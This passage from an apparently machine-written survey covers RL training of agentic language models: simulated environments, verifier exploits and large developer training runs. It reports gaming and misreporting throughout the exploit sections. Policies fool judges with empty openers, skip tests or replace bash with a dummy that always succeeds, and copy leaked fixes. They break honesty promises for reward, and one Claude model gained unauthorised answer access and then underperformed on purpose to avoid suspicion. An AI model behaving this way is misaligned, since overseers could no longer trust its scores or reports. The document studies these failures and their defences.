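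Exact matching makes these results look worse than they are, because some fields hold values that no model could predict, such as the time the tool ran. But in other errors, the models invented information. DeepSeek-V3.2 added an analysis of Sony when it was asked to analyse Toyota's shares. When a call submitted three wildlife sightings made about 12 days apart, DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly rejected them for having invalid latitudes. A policy trained on such rejections could learn to avoid actions that work.

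The policy often cannot tell that the state is wrong. On calls with three or more changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the state wrong. The policy would see the contradiction only if it later looked up the affected record.

Errors also accumulate over long episodes. Li and colleagues cite a single-step accuracy of about 99% in structured environments such as ALFWorld. If errors were independent, a simulator with that accuracy would complete 50 steps without a mistake 61% of the time. Accuracy may also fall during training, as the policy reaches situations that the simulator never learned about. One remedy is to store the state in a real database, as Agent World Model does, but this gives up some of the freedom that makes simulation attractive.

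### Controlling what the simulator writes

Another remedy is to tell the simulator more about the world it simulates. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that RL with simulated tools, when the simulator had no special instructions, lowered a policy's score from 32.4% to 31.5% on Tool Decathlon and raised it from 21.5% to 24.6% on MCPMark. Both tests use real software. The researchers then specified how the simulator should respond at each turn, including which errors to inject, which results to withhold and what final state counted as success. The scores rose to 36.1% on Tool Decathlon and 33.8% on MCPMark. They attribute the earlier failure to poor grounding, but the new instructions also made the training tasks harder, so either change could explain the gain.

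The choice of simulator also affects how much the policy improves. The researchers trained a policy on 4,000 simulated environments for a personal assistant that handles email, files and scheduling. The policy's score on one assistant benchmark rose from 47.9 to 55.0 with their largest simulator, a 397-billion-parameter model trained specifically for the role. The score was almost unchanged, at 47.8, when the simulator was Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model.

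Search is especially difficult to simulate. When a judge model compared simulated replies with real ones, the largest simulator scored 68.5 out of 100 on software engineering but only 37.8 on search. A policy trained on a simulated search engine might also learn the engine's invented facts as if they were real. To reduce this risk, the researchers made the whole world fictional, for example a version of 2030 in which 430 people have moved to Mars. Each world had a database of several hundred consistent made-up records. The policy had to search because it couldn't answer from memory, and the fictional setting made it less likely to confuse what it found with real facts.

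Training in 1,000 such worlds raised a 35-billion-parameter policy's score from 34.0 to 50.3 on WideSearch, a test of collecting information from the real web. Training with a live search engine for the same 60 steps reached 45.6. This is the strongest result here in favor of simulated over real search, but the two runs must have used different questions, since a live search engine can't find fictional answers.

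The simulated engine also gave only partial answers in its result summaries. The policy trained on it learned to open more pages, rising from 2.5 to 4.0 per attempt, while the policy trained on the live engine fell to 1.5. Much of the advantage may therefore come from the unhelpful summaries, and a developer could try the same thing with a real engine by shortening its summaries.

### Correcting predictions with real runs

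Yang and colleagues measured how much worse a policy performs when the simulator's errors go uncorrected. Their agents write programs for competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. A copy of the agent's original model reads each program and predicts its score instead of running it. The table shows a nine-billion-parameter agent's leaderboard percentiles on two sets of competitions that it hadn't trained on.

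| Source of reward | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | n/a | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Real runs | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predictions only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Predictions and real runs, uncorrected | not reported | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| Predictions corrected with real runs | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Training on predictions alone used 28% of the compute and achieved 71% of the gain on MLE-Dojo and 56% on DSBench. More training wouldn't necessarily close the gap, because a simulator, like a verifier, can have consistent biases that the policy learns to exploit. In the paper's mathematical analysis, the shortfall from such bias remains however long training continues.

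To correct the predictions, the system runs the programs from about 10% of the groups and compares their real scores with the predicted ones. If programs with a predicted score of 0.7 really score 0.5 on average, the system treats later predictions of 0.7 as 0.5. It also gives groups with real scores more weight, especially when the predictions are unreliable. Simply mixing in the real scores helped much less.

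The corrected run scored higher than training on real program executions, as did a similar run with a smaller agent. The theory predicts only that correction lets training reach the same level, so the extra points may be luck or have a cause that the analysis leaves out. The 3.4-fold saving in compute is easier to explain, since most programs never had to be executed.

### Simulated users

In many tool-use environments, the tools and database are ordinary software, and a language model plays the user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes over 20,000 tasks of this kind, in areas such as travel, retail and banking. DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the user, and the reward depends on whether the database ends in the right state, so the simulated user can mislead the policy but doesn't grade it.

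A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 40.7% on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench before training, 62.7% after imitating about 3,000 successful attempts, and 79.5% after RL. But it reached 77.5% without RL by imitating 20,000 attempts. An eight-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher with imitation (72.1%) than with RL (71.8%). These experiments are therefore stronger evidence for generated tasks than for RL with a simulated user. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and the test, which may have favoured policies that had practised with it.

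A separate experiment in *LOGIGEN* shows how this can happen. It trained one policy with a predictable simulated user (sampling temperature 0.1) and another with a more varied one (temperature 1.0). The predictable user produced higher rewards sooner. However, that policy's retail score peaked after 600 to 700 steps and then fell sharply when GPT-4.1 played the customer, while it held steady when DeepSeek-V3.2 did. The policy had adapted to one model's way of talking, and neither the training reward nor a test with that model revealed the problem. The policy trained with the more varied user maintained its score with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other.

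However, a simulated user can vary its wording and still be unrealistic. Li and colleagues describe UserLM-8b, a model trained on 384,000 real conversations to write the user's side. When it replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user, agents' success rates dropped sharply, because GPT-4o had been too cooperative. Tests with real people would show how much of the training carries over. UserRL, a set of training environments with simulated users, is one of the few projects whose developers confirmed their results that way.

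## Cases of models exploiting faulty verifiers and environments

A policy that has adapted to one simulated customer can keep earning high rewards while it serves other customers worse. Flawed judges, specifications and test systems cause similar failures. Developers usually notice these failures by checking something other than the reward, such as the length or content of the answers.

### Near-empty answers that satisfied a judge

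*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and decided whether the response matched the reference. The policy ended up writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", and the judge kept approving them even though it had the reference answer. Responses also shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the policy moved sharply away from its starting point, which exposed the collapse.

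The researchers then gave ten near-empty responses, such as a blank space or a colon, to various judges. The table shows how often each judge accepted them on a set of questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Average of ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
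| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

If a judge accepts an opener on 70% of problems, a policy that solves fewer than 70% of them gets more reward by writing the opener than by trying to solve them. The opener is only a few tokens long, so it is easy to learn.

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues retrained the judge with examples of empty responses. They had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong answers. They added the fragments to 160,000 existing examples and trained new judges with 7 and 32 billion parameters. An older judge, built from the same 7-billion-parameter model but trained without the fragments, accepted "Thought process:" as an answer to 10.9% of a set of open-ended questions. The new one accepted it for 2.0%. None of the ten test responses appeared among the fragments, so the judge had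 generalized beyond its training examples. It also agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers. But the fragments all came from the beginnings of solutions, and the researchers note that empty phrases can also come at the end, for example when a model says it has checked its work.

### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

A formal proof checker isn't affected by an opening phrase, but it can only check the statement it receives. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs in Dafny, a language in which each program comes with a formal specification and an automatic verifier tries to prove that the program meets it. The model received an English description and a specification, and had to fill in the missing code. The reward was 1 if the program passed verification, 0.1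 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. A further check gave 0 to any program that changed the specification or switched verification off.

The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Even if every failed program had earned partial credit for compiling, at least 53% of programs must have passed verification to reach that average. But many of the specifications were poor. For one problem, the specification required only that the result not be negative, so the policy returned zero. For another, the specification included a function that computed the right answer, so the policy called it. Both proofs were valid, and the check against cheating didn't flag them because the policy hadn't changed the specifications.

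Tan discovered this by reading the policy's programs for five validation problems, logged throughout training. The programs had become very short and hardly changed between checkpoints. Five problems are too few to show how much of the reward was spurious, but Tan's fix gives some indication. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark for difficulty, for how well the specification matched the description, and for how much of the solution it gave away. Only 1,149 tasks passed, including 196 of the 677 from APPS, the collection of programming problems used for the first run, though the filter rejected some tasks merely for being too easy.

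On the filtered tasks, a new run raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. This gain is more credible, but the gap between 31.1% and 58.1% doesn't measure the cheating in the first run, because the tasks were different and the new policy could revise its programs after seeing the verifier's error messages. The filter also let through some specifications that gave away part of the solution.

### Tampering with a coding environment

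In a coding environment, the policy may be able to change the system that scores it. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes how the open-weight model GPT-OSS discovered exploits during RL without prior training on documents about them. One exploit was to raise an exception that makes the test software skip a test, because the reward function gave skipped tests a perfect score.

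The researchers had also built a synthetic environment with many tests that the policy could not overwrite or write special cases for. They expected getting around these tests to take real reasoning. Instead, GPT-OSS replaced bash, the program that runs commands on the machine, with a dummy that always reports success.

Protecting the tests was not enough while the policy controlled the machine that ran them. A more secure design would copy only the finished code to a clean machine and run the tests there. That would stop the dummy program but not the skipped test, because the submitted code can itself raise the exception that causes the skip. The reward function would also have to count a skipped test as a failure. Each exploit needs its own fix, which is especially hard for developers who generate thousands of environments and can't read all the scoring code.

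An independent measure of ability won't always reveal a shortcut. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained in four controlled environments learned to overstate how correct their answers were, copy text that raised automatic scores, and edit an exposed score field. In some cases, ordinary performance held steady or improved while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts also became harder to remove once the model had learned them.

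### Whether RL teaches models to side with the grader

Fixing one exploit helps less if training has also taught the model a general habit of working out what the grader will reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this habit, which they call reward-seeking, in checkpoints from a single RL run of OpenAI's o3. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

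Reward-seeking is hard to observe, because a model that pursues reward and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore created a conflict:

1. They made two copies of a checkpoint.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards one behaviour and the developers want another. For the second copy, they swapped the preferences.
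3. They gave both copies the same task and measured how differently they behaved.

They used documents because a model might disbelieve an odd preference stated in the prompt, or recognise it as a test.

In one task, the model must either keep an explicit promise of honesty or break it to finish the work. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 24% when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

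Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints also sided more with the grader on matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use, although the strength of the trend varied. Behaviour changed little over the run when the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader. This suggests the trend was not just a result of later checkpoints learning the documents better, which should have shifted these results too.

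Training a model to exploit tests seems to make it shift further towards the grader's preference. The original gpt-oss-120b shifted by 33 points, while a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

It isn't clear how widely the o3 result applies. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Olmo probably went through much less RL than o3, so both results can be right, but they suggest that RL doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

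A model's tendency to cheat may also depend on signs that a task is graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. It cheated on graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It did help with requests it would normally refuse, but only when the prompt mentioned a grade and a grader was clearly visible.

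### A prediction about varied training

The o3 result comes from measuring one run over time. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

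A simplified example shows why. Suppose a run multiplies the odds of a strategy by 3,000 if every update rewards it. At the start, the general strategy of working out what the grader checks is 100 times rarer than a trick that works in only one environment. If the run uses only that environment, both grow equally and the general strategy stays 100 times rarer. With ten environments, each with its own trick, only a tenth of the updates reward any one trick, so its odds grow by the tenth root of 3,000, or about 2.2. Every update still rewards the general strategy, so its odds grow 3,000-fold and it ends up about 13 times as common as each trick. *Physics of RL* proposed a similar hypothesis earlier, using a mathematical toy model.

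The same arithmetic also favours good general strategies, such as checking one's work, and the experiments on generated environments suggest that variety improves ability. Varied environments are therefore not a mistake in themselves. The danger depends on how often a model gets more reward by satisfying the grader than by doing the task.

Related equations have predicted real training runs fairly well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Under this equation, a trait spreads if it tends to occur alongside success, whether or not it causes it. Their estimates closely tracked how traits changed in models trained with GRPO. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes fitting one learning constant to a single run, then predicting the gain in each part of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation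 of 0.79. The same constant predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards.

These results support the general approach more than the claim about variety. Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one run, not runs with different amounts of variety, so their results don't test that claim. A direct test would train one copy of a model on a few environments and another on many, with equal compute, then apply their method to both.

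### Comparing the remedies

A larger judge isn't always a stronger verifier. Qwen2.5 72B accepted near-empty answers more than five times as often as the 7B version. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, attributes this kind of weakness to judges that solve the question themselves instead of assessing the response, and notes that larger models do this more. Zhao and colleagues' results fit that explanation, since removing the question from the judge's prompt helped substantially. That change takes no extra inference but requires a reference answer to compare with. Strengthening the verifier, the most obvious remedy, would not have helped Tan, whose verifier already checked proofs correctly but whose specifications needed work.

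Hidden tests stop a policy from tailoring its code to the test inputs, but they wouldn't have stopped the dummy version of bash, which made any test appear to pass. They may be most valuable when they never affect the reward, because a growing gap between the reward and the hidden score then reveals an exploit. Once the reward depends on them, the policy can learn to exploit their weaknesses too.

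Retraining the verifier has the clearest experimental support here, and 20,000 single-sentence examples are easy to produce. But someone has to notice the exploit first, which delays the fix. In its work on proofs, DeepSeek partly avoided this delay by repeatedly retraining the verifier on the current prover's output.

Human audits are good at that first step. Tan read five problems and found what roughly 200,000 calls to the Dafny verifier had not. But small audits usually find only common exploits. If 1% of rollouts contain an exploit, a random sample of five has about a 5% chance of including one, and a sample needs about 300 rollouts for a 95% chance. At 100,000 tokens per rollout, 300 rollouts contain 30 million tokens, far more than people can read closely. A model could read them first and send suspicious rollouts to a person.

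Developers can also train the policy to behave better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI mixed a small amount of RL on traits such as truthfulness into ordinary training. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports improvement on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered reward hacking among other things. Simply penalising cheating is riskier. Christiano (2026) warns in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models sometimes respond by cheating more cleverly, and argues that no existing fix is reliable yet.

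### Whether more checking keeps pace with the policy

Zhao and colleagues tried using more inference on the same judge, either by asking it to reason before its verdict or by taking a majority vote over several verdicts. Neither method was a reliable defence, and both could make the problem worse. Voting can backfire when the judge usually accepts a bad answer, and training drives a policy towards such answers. If a judge accepts a certain empty answer 30% of the time, and its verdicts are independent, a majority of five accepts it only 16% of the time. But if it accepts the answer 70% of the time, the majority accepts it 84% of the time.

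Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, is more hopeful about scaling the checker along with the policy. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from December 2026, describes his argument that making independent monitoring models more capable as the main models grow can help catch misbehaviour such as escaping a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation. This is plausible, particularly if the monitor can inspect files and commands that the policy can't alter. The results on judge size suggest that developers would have to test each new monitor against exploits rather than assume that a more capable one resists them.

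A more capable policy can also anticipate being checked. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". When a reward-seeking policy correctly predicts what an accurate grader will reward, using more inference compute for grading would reveal nothing to penalise, even if the policy would behave differently without a grader.

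## Reports from large training runs

The controlled experiments on attempts, verification and environments mostly used small models. Developers' reports describe much larger runs, but those runs usually change many things at once. *MiMo-V2.6* is the most useful report here because Xiaomi set out to increase all three uses of inference in one run and published the cost.

### The size and cost of Xiaomi's run

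Xiaomi trained two mixture-of-experts models, Pro and Flash. Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters, with 42 billion active for each token, and Flash has 310 billion, with 15 billion active. Rollouts could be up to a million tokens long, and each training step used about 25,000 of them, totaling 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. Coding made up 68% of the tasks, visual design 13% and general tool use 12%, with the rest split between cybersecurity and context following.

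| | Pro | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of RL | $2.6 million | $0.9 million |
| DeepSWE score before RL | 58.4 | 48.7 |
| DeepSWE score after RL | 72.6 | 65.7 |

Flash gained 17.0 points at about a third of the cost of Pro's 14.2-point gain. Flash also started from a lower score, which probably left it more tasks of medium difficulty to learn from.

Based on the cost shares given earlier, Pro's training cost about $1.14 million for generating rollouts, $1.13 million for updating the weights and $0.33 million for grading. A timeline of interruptions in the report covers 30 steps, or about 750,000 rollouts. If the run had only those 30 steps, each rollout used in training cost about $1.50 to generate, $1.50 to train on and 44 cents to grade. These averages include the cost of rollouts that Xiaomi generated and then filtered out.

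Excluding grading, generation and updates cost almost the same in Xiaomi's run. Khatri and colleagues used 80% of their GPUs for generation, and Chen and colleagues used 75% in one run. A share of GPUs isn't the same as a share of cost, but Xiaomi also made generation more efficient in several ways. In Pro, 60 of the 70 layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens, which keeps the KV cache small. When a rollout is waiting for a tool, Xiaomi moves its cache to ordinary memory so that another rollout can use the GPU. A small draft model proposes several tokens at a time for the main model to check. Tuning the draft model on RL rollouts and running it at lower precision raised throughput by about 10%.

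In Xiaomi's preliminary experiments, AdamW, the usual algorithm for turning gradients into weight changes, became less efficient as the batch size grew. Xiaomi switched to a variant of Muon, a newer algorithm, before RL began. The report gives no figures for the loss of efficiency, but the finding suggests that when rollouts take less compute, generating more of them per step doesn't always make learning faster.

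Across 25 sources of tasks, the average number of generated tokens varied by a factor of 90 and the average duration by a factor of 66. If the trainer took whichever rollouts finished first, short tasks would fill each batch. Xiaomi's scheduler therefore starts extra rollouts for slow sources. It also does this for sources where it discards many groups because every attempt in the group passed or every attempt failed.

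### Environments for different kinds of work

Xiaomi's coding tasks come from GitHub changes, requests by its own employees, detailed specifications, functions in existing software, and long projects that agents build up by adding requirements. It also used public and licensed tasks. Besides the audit of four attempts described earlier, Xiaomi ran the tests eight times on each task with a known repair. The tests for the bug had to fail before the repair and pass after it in every run, which removes tests whose results vary by chance.

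For office work, a planning agent designs a workspace, and other agents fill its files and databases in parallel. A reviewing agent then checks that names, dates and totals agree across the files. The software tools are local imitations that Xiaomi can reset after each rollout. Programs check fixed facts, such as a value in a database, and a language model checks more open-ended requirements. To test these checks, Xiaomi collected attempts from models of different ability and had an agent look for checks that rejected good work or accepted bad work. It also wrote solutions that looked right but didn't do the task.

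In the cybersecurity tasks, the policy must write an input that triggers a particular known bug. Large programs can crash in dozens of ways, so a crash alone doesn't show that the input triggered the right bug. The verifier is a short program that compares the type and location of the crash with those in the original bug report. Xiaomi decided against a language-model judge because it gave different verdicts on the same input. Using more inference for verification would have been a mistake here, since the short program was more reliable and needed almost no compute.

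Xiaomi also varied the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. It wrote several simple harnesses and trained on four of them in a dedicated coding run. The average DeepSWE pass rate on three harnesses outside the training set rose from about 50% to 66%, so some of what the policy learned clearly carries over to unfamiliar harnesses. Xiaomi doesn't report how a policy trained on only one harness performs on the same three, so we don't know how much training on several harnesses helped.

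### Keeping the policy from copying answers

In early experiments, Xiaomi's coding agents often looked up the published fix for a bug instead of working it out. Asked to repair an error in the testing tool pytest, one agent installed a newer version of pytest and read its source code. The resulting patch can pass every test. Xiaomi responded in stages:

1. Before RL, it trained the model on examples in which the model recognises such a shortcut, corrects itself and returns to the task.
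2. It removed build logs, leftover patches and later versions of the code from the environments, and blocked access to outside sources of the fix.
3. A "hack agent" searched the environments for remaining leaks. Xiaomi closed the ones it found and ran the agent again, until the agent found no more.
4. During training, Xiaomi regularly audited rollouts, and the grader set the reward to zero when it confirmed that a rollout had relied on a leaked answer.

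The hack agent found many routes that the policy had not yet used, so extra inference before training helped directly here. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout both runs. With 25,000 rollouts per step, there could still be almost 500 confirmed hacks in a step, plus any that the grader missed. Xiaomi ran no comparable training without these defences, so it's unclear how much each stage contributed.

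### Ranking solutions that pass the same tests

Two patches can pass the same tests even if one is a precise repair and the other rewrites half the program. Ordinary GRPO gives both the same advantage. Xiaomi used two methods to tell such patches apart, on separate sets of coding tasks.

Groupwise Reward Synthesis is for some of the tasks that the policy usually passes:

1. Before training, Xiaomi collects several attempts at a task.
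2. An agent compares them and writes two rubrics, one for the quality of the solution and one for how the policy worked, such as whether it checked the effects of its changes.
3. During training, a grading agent enters each rollout's environment and scores it on both rubrics.
4. The reward is the test result (1 or 0) multiplied by the two scores.

A solution that passes the tests and scores 0.9 and 0.8 on the rubrics receives a reward of 0.72, the product of the two scores. A solution that fails the tests receives zero, whatever its rubric scores. If all 16 rollouts pass, their rewards can still differ, so the policy can learn from a group that would otherwise have provided no training signal. Attempts are compared once per task, and the resulting rubrics can be reused for every later rollout.

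Groupwise Advantage Redistribution covers the remaining coding tasks. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, describe it in detail:

1. When every rollout in a group has finished, the system keeps the group only if some passed and some failed.
2. It puts all the patches, test results and records of the work in one workspace with the repository.
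3. A grading agent reads them, runs extra tests where needed, and cancels the reward of any rollout that relied on a leaked answer.
4. The agent scores each passing solution from 1 to 5 on its approach, its precision, how few unnecessary changes it makes, its side effects, and how well it fits the existing code.
5. These scores determine a ranking, with ties allowed, and the ranking gives each passing solution a factor f between 0.2 and 1.
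6. The system multiplies each passing solution's advantage by its factor, then scales all of them up so that their total is the same as before.

For a passing solution with advantage A_i, the new advantage is

λ × f_i × A_i, where λ = (sum of A_j) / (sum of f_j × A_j)

and both sums run over the passing solutions. Take a group of four with three passes, using advantages without division by the standard deviation. Each pass starts with +0.25 and the failure with −0.75. If the factors are 1, 0.85 and 0.4, λ is 1.33 and the passes get about +0.33, +0.28 and +0.13. These still add up to 0.75, which balances the failure.

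In practice, Dong and colleagues limit λ to 1.5 for Flash and then subtract the group's average again. This matters most when only one rollout passes. Under the formula alone, that rollout keeps its full advantage however poor its solution, because there is no better one to give the credit to. With the limit, a single pass in a group of 16 that gets the lowest factor has an advantage of about 0.32 instead of 0.94, so the policy learns less from a rare success if the grader rates its code poorly.

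Xiaomi first used Claude Opus 5 as the grading agent, which took about 2,000 seconds per group, then replaced it with a pre-RL version of Pro, which took about 600 seconds. Grading runs while the policy generates rollouts for other tasks, so the delay doesn't stop training.

### What Xiaomi tested by experiment

Online grading is the only one of the three uses of inference with a controlled test, the code-only comparison mentioned earlier. Dong and colleagues ran it on Flash with 128 tasks per step. The table compares three versions at step 28.

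| Training | DeepSWE pass rate | Average tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 50.2% | 191,900 |
| Ranking without scaling back up | 56.2% | 236,000 |
| Ranking with scaling back up | 62.2% | 172,900 |

The 12-point gap between the first and last rows is partly due to a sharp decline in the first run. Its pass rate was 58.5% at step 20 but then fell so quickly that the researchers stopped the run at step 28. The run with the full method went on to peak at 63.4%, about five points above the first run's score at step 20. On SWE-bench Pro, another set of software repair tasks, training with tests alone levelled off at about 59%, while the full method reached 62.5% at step 52.

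The run in the middle row also used the grader, but it lowered the advantages of weaker solutions without restoring the total, which left the penalties for failure larger than the rewards for success. Its training rollouts grew from 47,100 to 114,100 tokens in 30 steps, compared with growth to 69,900 under the full method. How a grader's verdicts are used in training can therefore matter as much as having them.

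Xiaomi might have got the same benefit for less by controlling length in a simpler way. Grading added about 15% to the other costs of the main Pro run. Spending that on more steps would not have rescued the run with tests alone, which was getting worse. Xiaomi's main runs average the training objective over tasks, which Xiaomi credits with preventing rapid growth in length, whereas the controlled runs averaged over tokens. The main runs also penalise successful rollouts that are much longer than others for the same task. Neither measure requires a grader, and Xiaomi doesn't compare them with grading. Because the main runs already control length in these ways, the gain from grading may be smaller there than in the controlled runs.

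The grader also cancels rewards for copied answers, so some of its benefit may come from that rather than from ranking legitimate solutions. Dong and colleagues report one run of each kind, so chance could explain some of the difference in stability, though the difference is large.

Claude Opus 5 also reviewed anonymised attempts at 30 tasks to test whether the code itself had improved. It gave the graded policy an average of 4.03 out of 5, against 3.70 for the other. It used the same five criteria as the grader in training, so the result mainly shows that the policy learned to meet those criteria. It doesn't show whether the software's maintainers would prefer that policy's patches.

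Xiaomi ran no equivalent tests for attempts or environments, such as comparing the Pro run with one that had smaller groups, a shorter length limit or fewer kinds of task. The other clean experiment in *MiMo-V2.6* concerns the router, the part of a mixture-of-experts model that chooses which experts process each token. When RL could change the router, the share of experts that received very little work rose from 0.5% to 22% in 20 steps. When Xiaomi froze it, the share stayed near 1%. Putting the original router back into the unbalanced model restored the balance without changing its benchmark results. This is useful for training because uneven loads waste GPUs, but it doesn't show how to divide inference between the three uses.

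### DeepSeek's separate specialists

Xiaomi trained on all its domains in a single run. *DeepSeek-V4* takes a different approach, using GRPO to train a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agentic work and following instructions. It then combines more than ten of these specialists into one model by on-policy distillation:

1. The final model, called the student, writes its own rollouts.
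2. A specialist reads each rollout and calculates how probable it considers every possible next token at each position.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

The quantity to minimise is a weighted sum over the specialists,

w₁ × D(student, specialist 1) + w₂ × D(student, specialist 2) + …

where D is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the specialist's. The student gets feedback on every token, instead of one reward for the whole rollout, and this stage needs no verifier. It still needs inference, since the student has to write the rollouts. The specialists only read them, which costs much less per token.

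DeepSeek used this stage in place of the mixed RL stage in its previous model's training. It argues that distillation avoids the loss of performance that often comes from mixing domains in RL. Xiaomi's run is some evidence that mixed RL can avoid this loss, since scores in coding, office workflows and visual design all rose together. But Xiaomi also distilled several teachers into the final model afterwards, partly to cover tasks that are hard to verify. Neither company compares distillation with mixed RL at equal compute.

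For tasks that a simple program can't check, DeepSeek's policy judges rollouts itself using a rubric, and RL improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek says that this makes scoring robust and requires few human labels, but its description of the method includes no accuracy figures. Those figures would be useful because in Plesner and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained against a judge built from its own original model ended up below its starting score. DeepSeek's judge keeps learning, which may help, but it is also likely to have the same blind spots as the policy because they share weights.

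DeepSeek trained specialist models for different amounts of reasoning, using different length penalties and context limits. In testing, V4-Pro had a context limit of 128,000 tokens in its High mode and 384,000 in its Max mode. On Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored 27.4% in High and 38.3% in Max. On a 2026 mathematics competition, where High was already close to the maximum score, the results were 94.0% and 95.2%. Longer reasoning helped on the harder problems, but the modes differed both in training and at test time, so the scores don't isolate the effect of longer rollouts in RL.

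The report also describes the systems needed to run so many agents. One cluster can manage hundreds of thousands of sandboxes (isolated environments for running an agent's commands) at once. Each sandbox keeps a log of commands and results. If a higher-priority job interrupts training, the system later replays the logged results instead of running the commands again. Rerunning a command that deletes a file, for example, might produce an error that didn't occur in the original attempt, because the file is already gone.

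### What other developers disclose

*Kimi K3* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes agentic RL with contexts of up to a million tokens on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion active. Study notes by Diogenes, also titled *Kimi K3*, describe nine specialists, each trained for a combination of domain and reasoning effort, which Moonshot then distilled into one model. Moonshot's overall approach is therefore closer to DeepSeek's than to Xiaomi's.

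Moonshot used 51 million sandboxes in Kimi K3's agentic training, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. If each sandbox held one rollout, that would equal the number of rollouts in about 2,000 of Xiaomi's training steps. But some sandboxes may have been used for other purposes, such as building or testing tasks, so the figure doesn't show that Moonshot trained on 51 million rollouts.

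NVIDIA reports about 1.2 million rollouts and 21 verifiers for Nemotron 3 Super. Xiaomi's run generates about that many rollouts in 48 steps. Rollout counts are hard to compare without lengths, since long rollouts use far more compute than short ones.

The table collects these disclosures. A blank cell means the comparison lacks that information, though the developer may have published it.

| Model | Rollout length | Environments | Verifiers | Cost share |
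|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | average 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, up to 1 million | coding, office work, design, cybersecurity | tests, rules and model-based graders | 43.8% rollouts, 12.7% grading, 43.5% updates |
| DeepSeek-V4 | system supports 1 million tokens | hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once | rules, tests and the policy as judge | |
| Kimi K3 | up to 1 million tokens | 51 million sandboxes | | |
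| Nemotron 3 Super | | | 21 verifiers | |

Xiaomi's is the only cost breakdown here, so its 56.5% for inference may not be typical. The share would rise with slower generation or judges that need more compute, and fall if most tasks had rule-based checks that need little. Distillation would change the categories, because running a specialist model over a rollout is inference but neither generates an attempt nor verifies one in the usual sense.

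### How far the reports can be trusted as evidence

These reports give the strongest evidence on whether agentic RL is feasible with very large models and long contexts. Xiaomi and Moonshot both describe using it on models with over a trillion parameters and contexts of up to a million tokens. Xiaomi also lists interruptions to training. GPU memory failed, a grader became unreachable over the network, and the scheduler underestimated the length of rollouts because the short ones finished first. Late in the Flash run, longer rollouts used up the memory of the machines that prepared the training batches.

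The cost figures are also useful, but the $2.6 million covers only Pro's RL, not its pre-training or the preliminary experiments that helped Xiaomi choose its methods. A developer without that experience would probably spend more.

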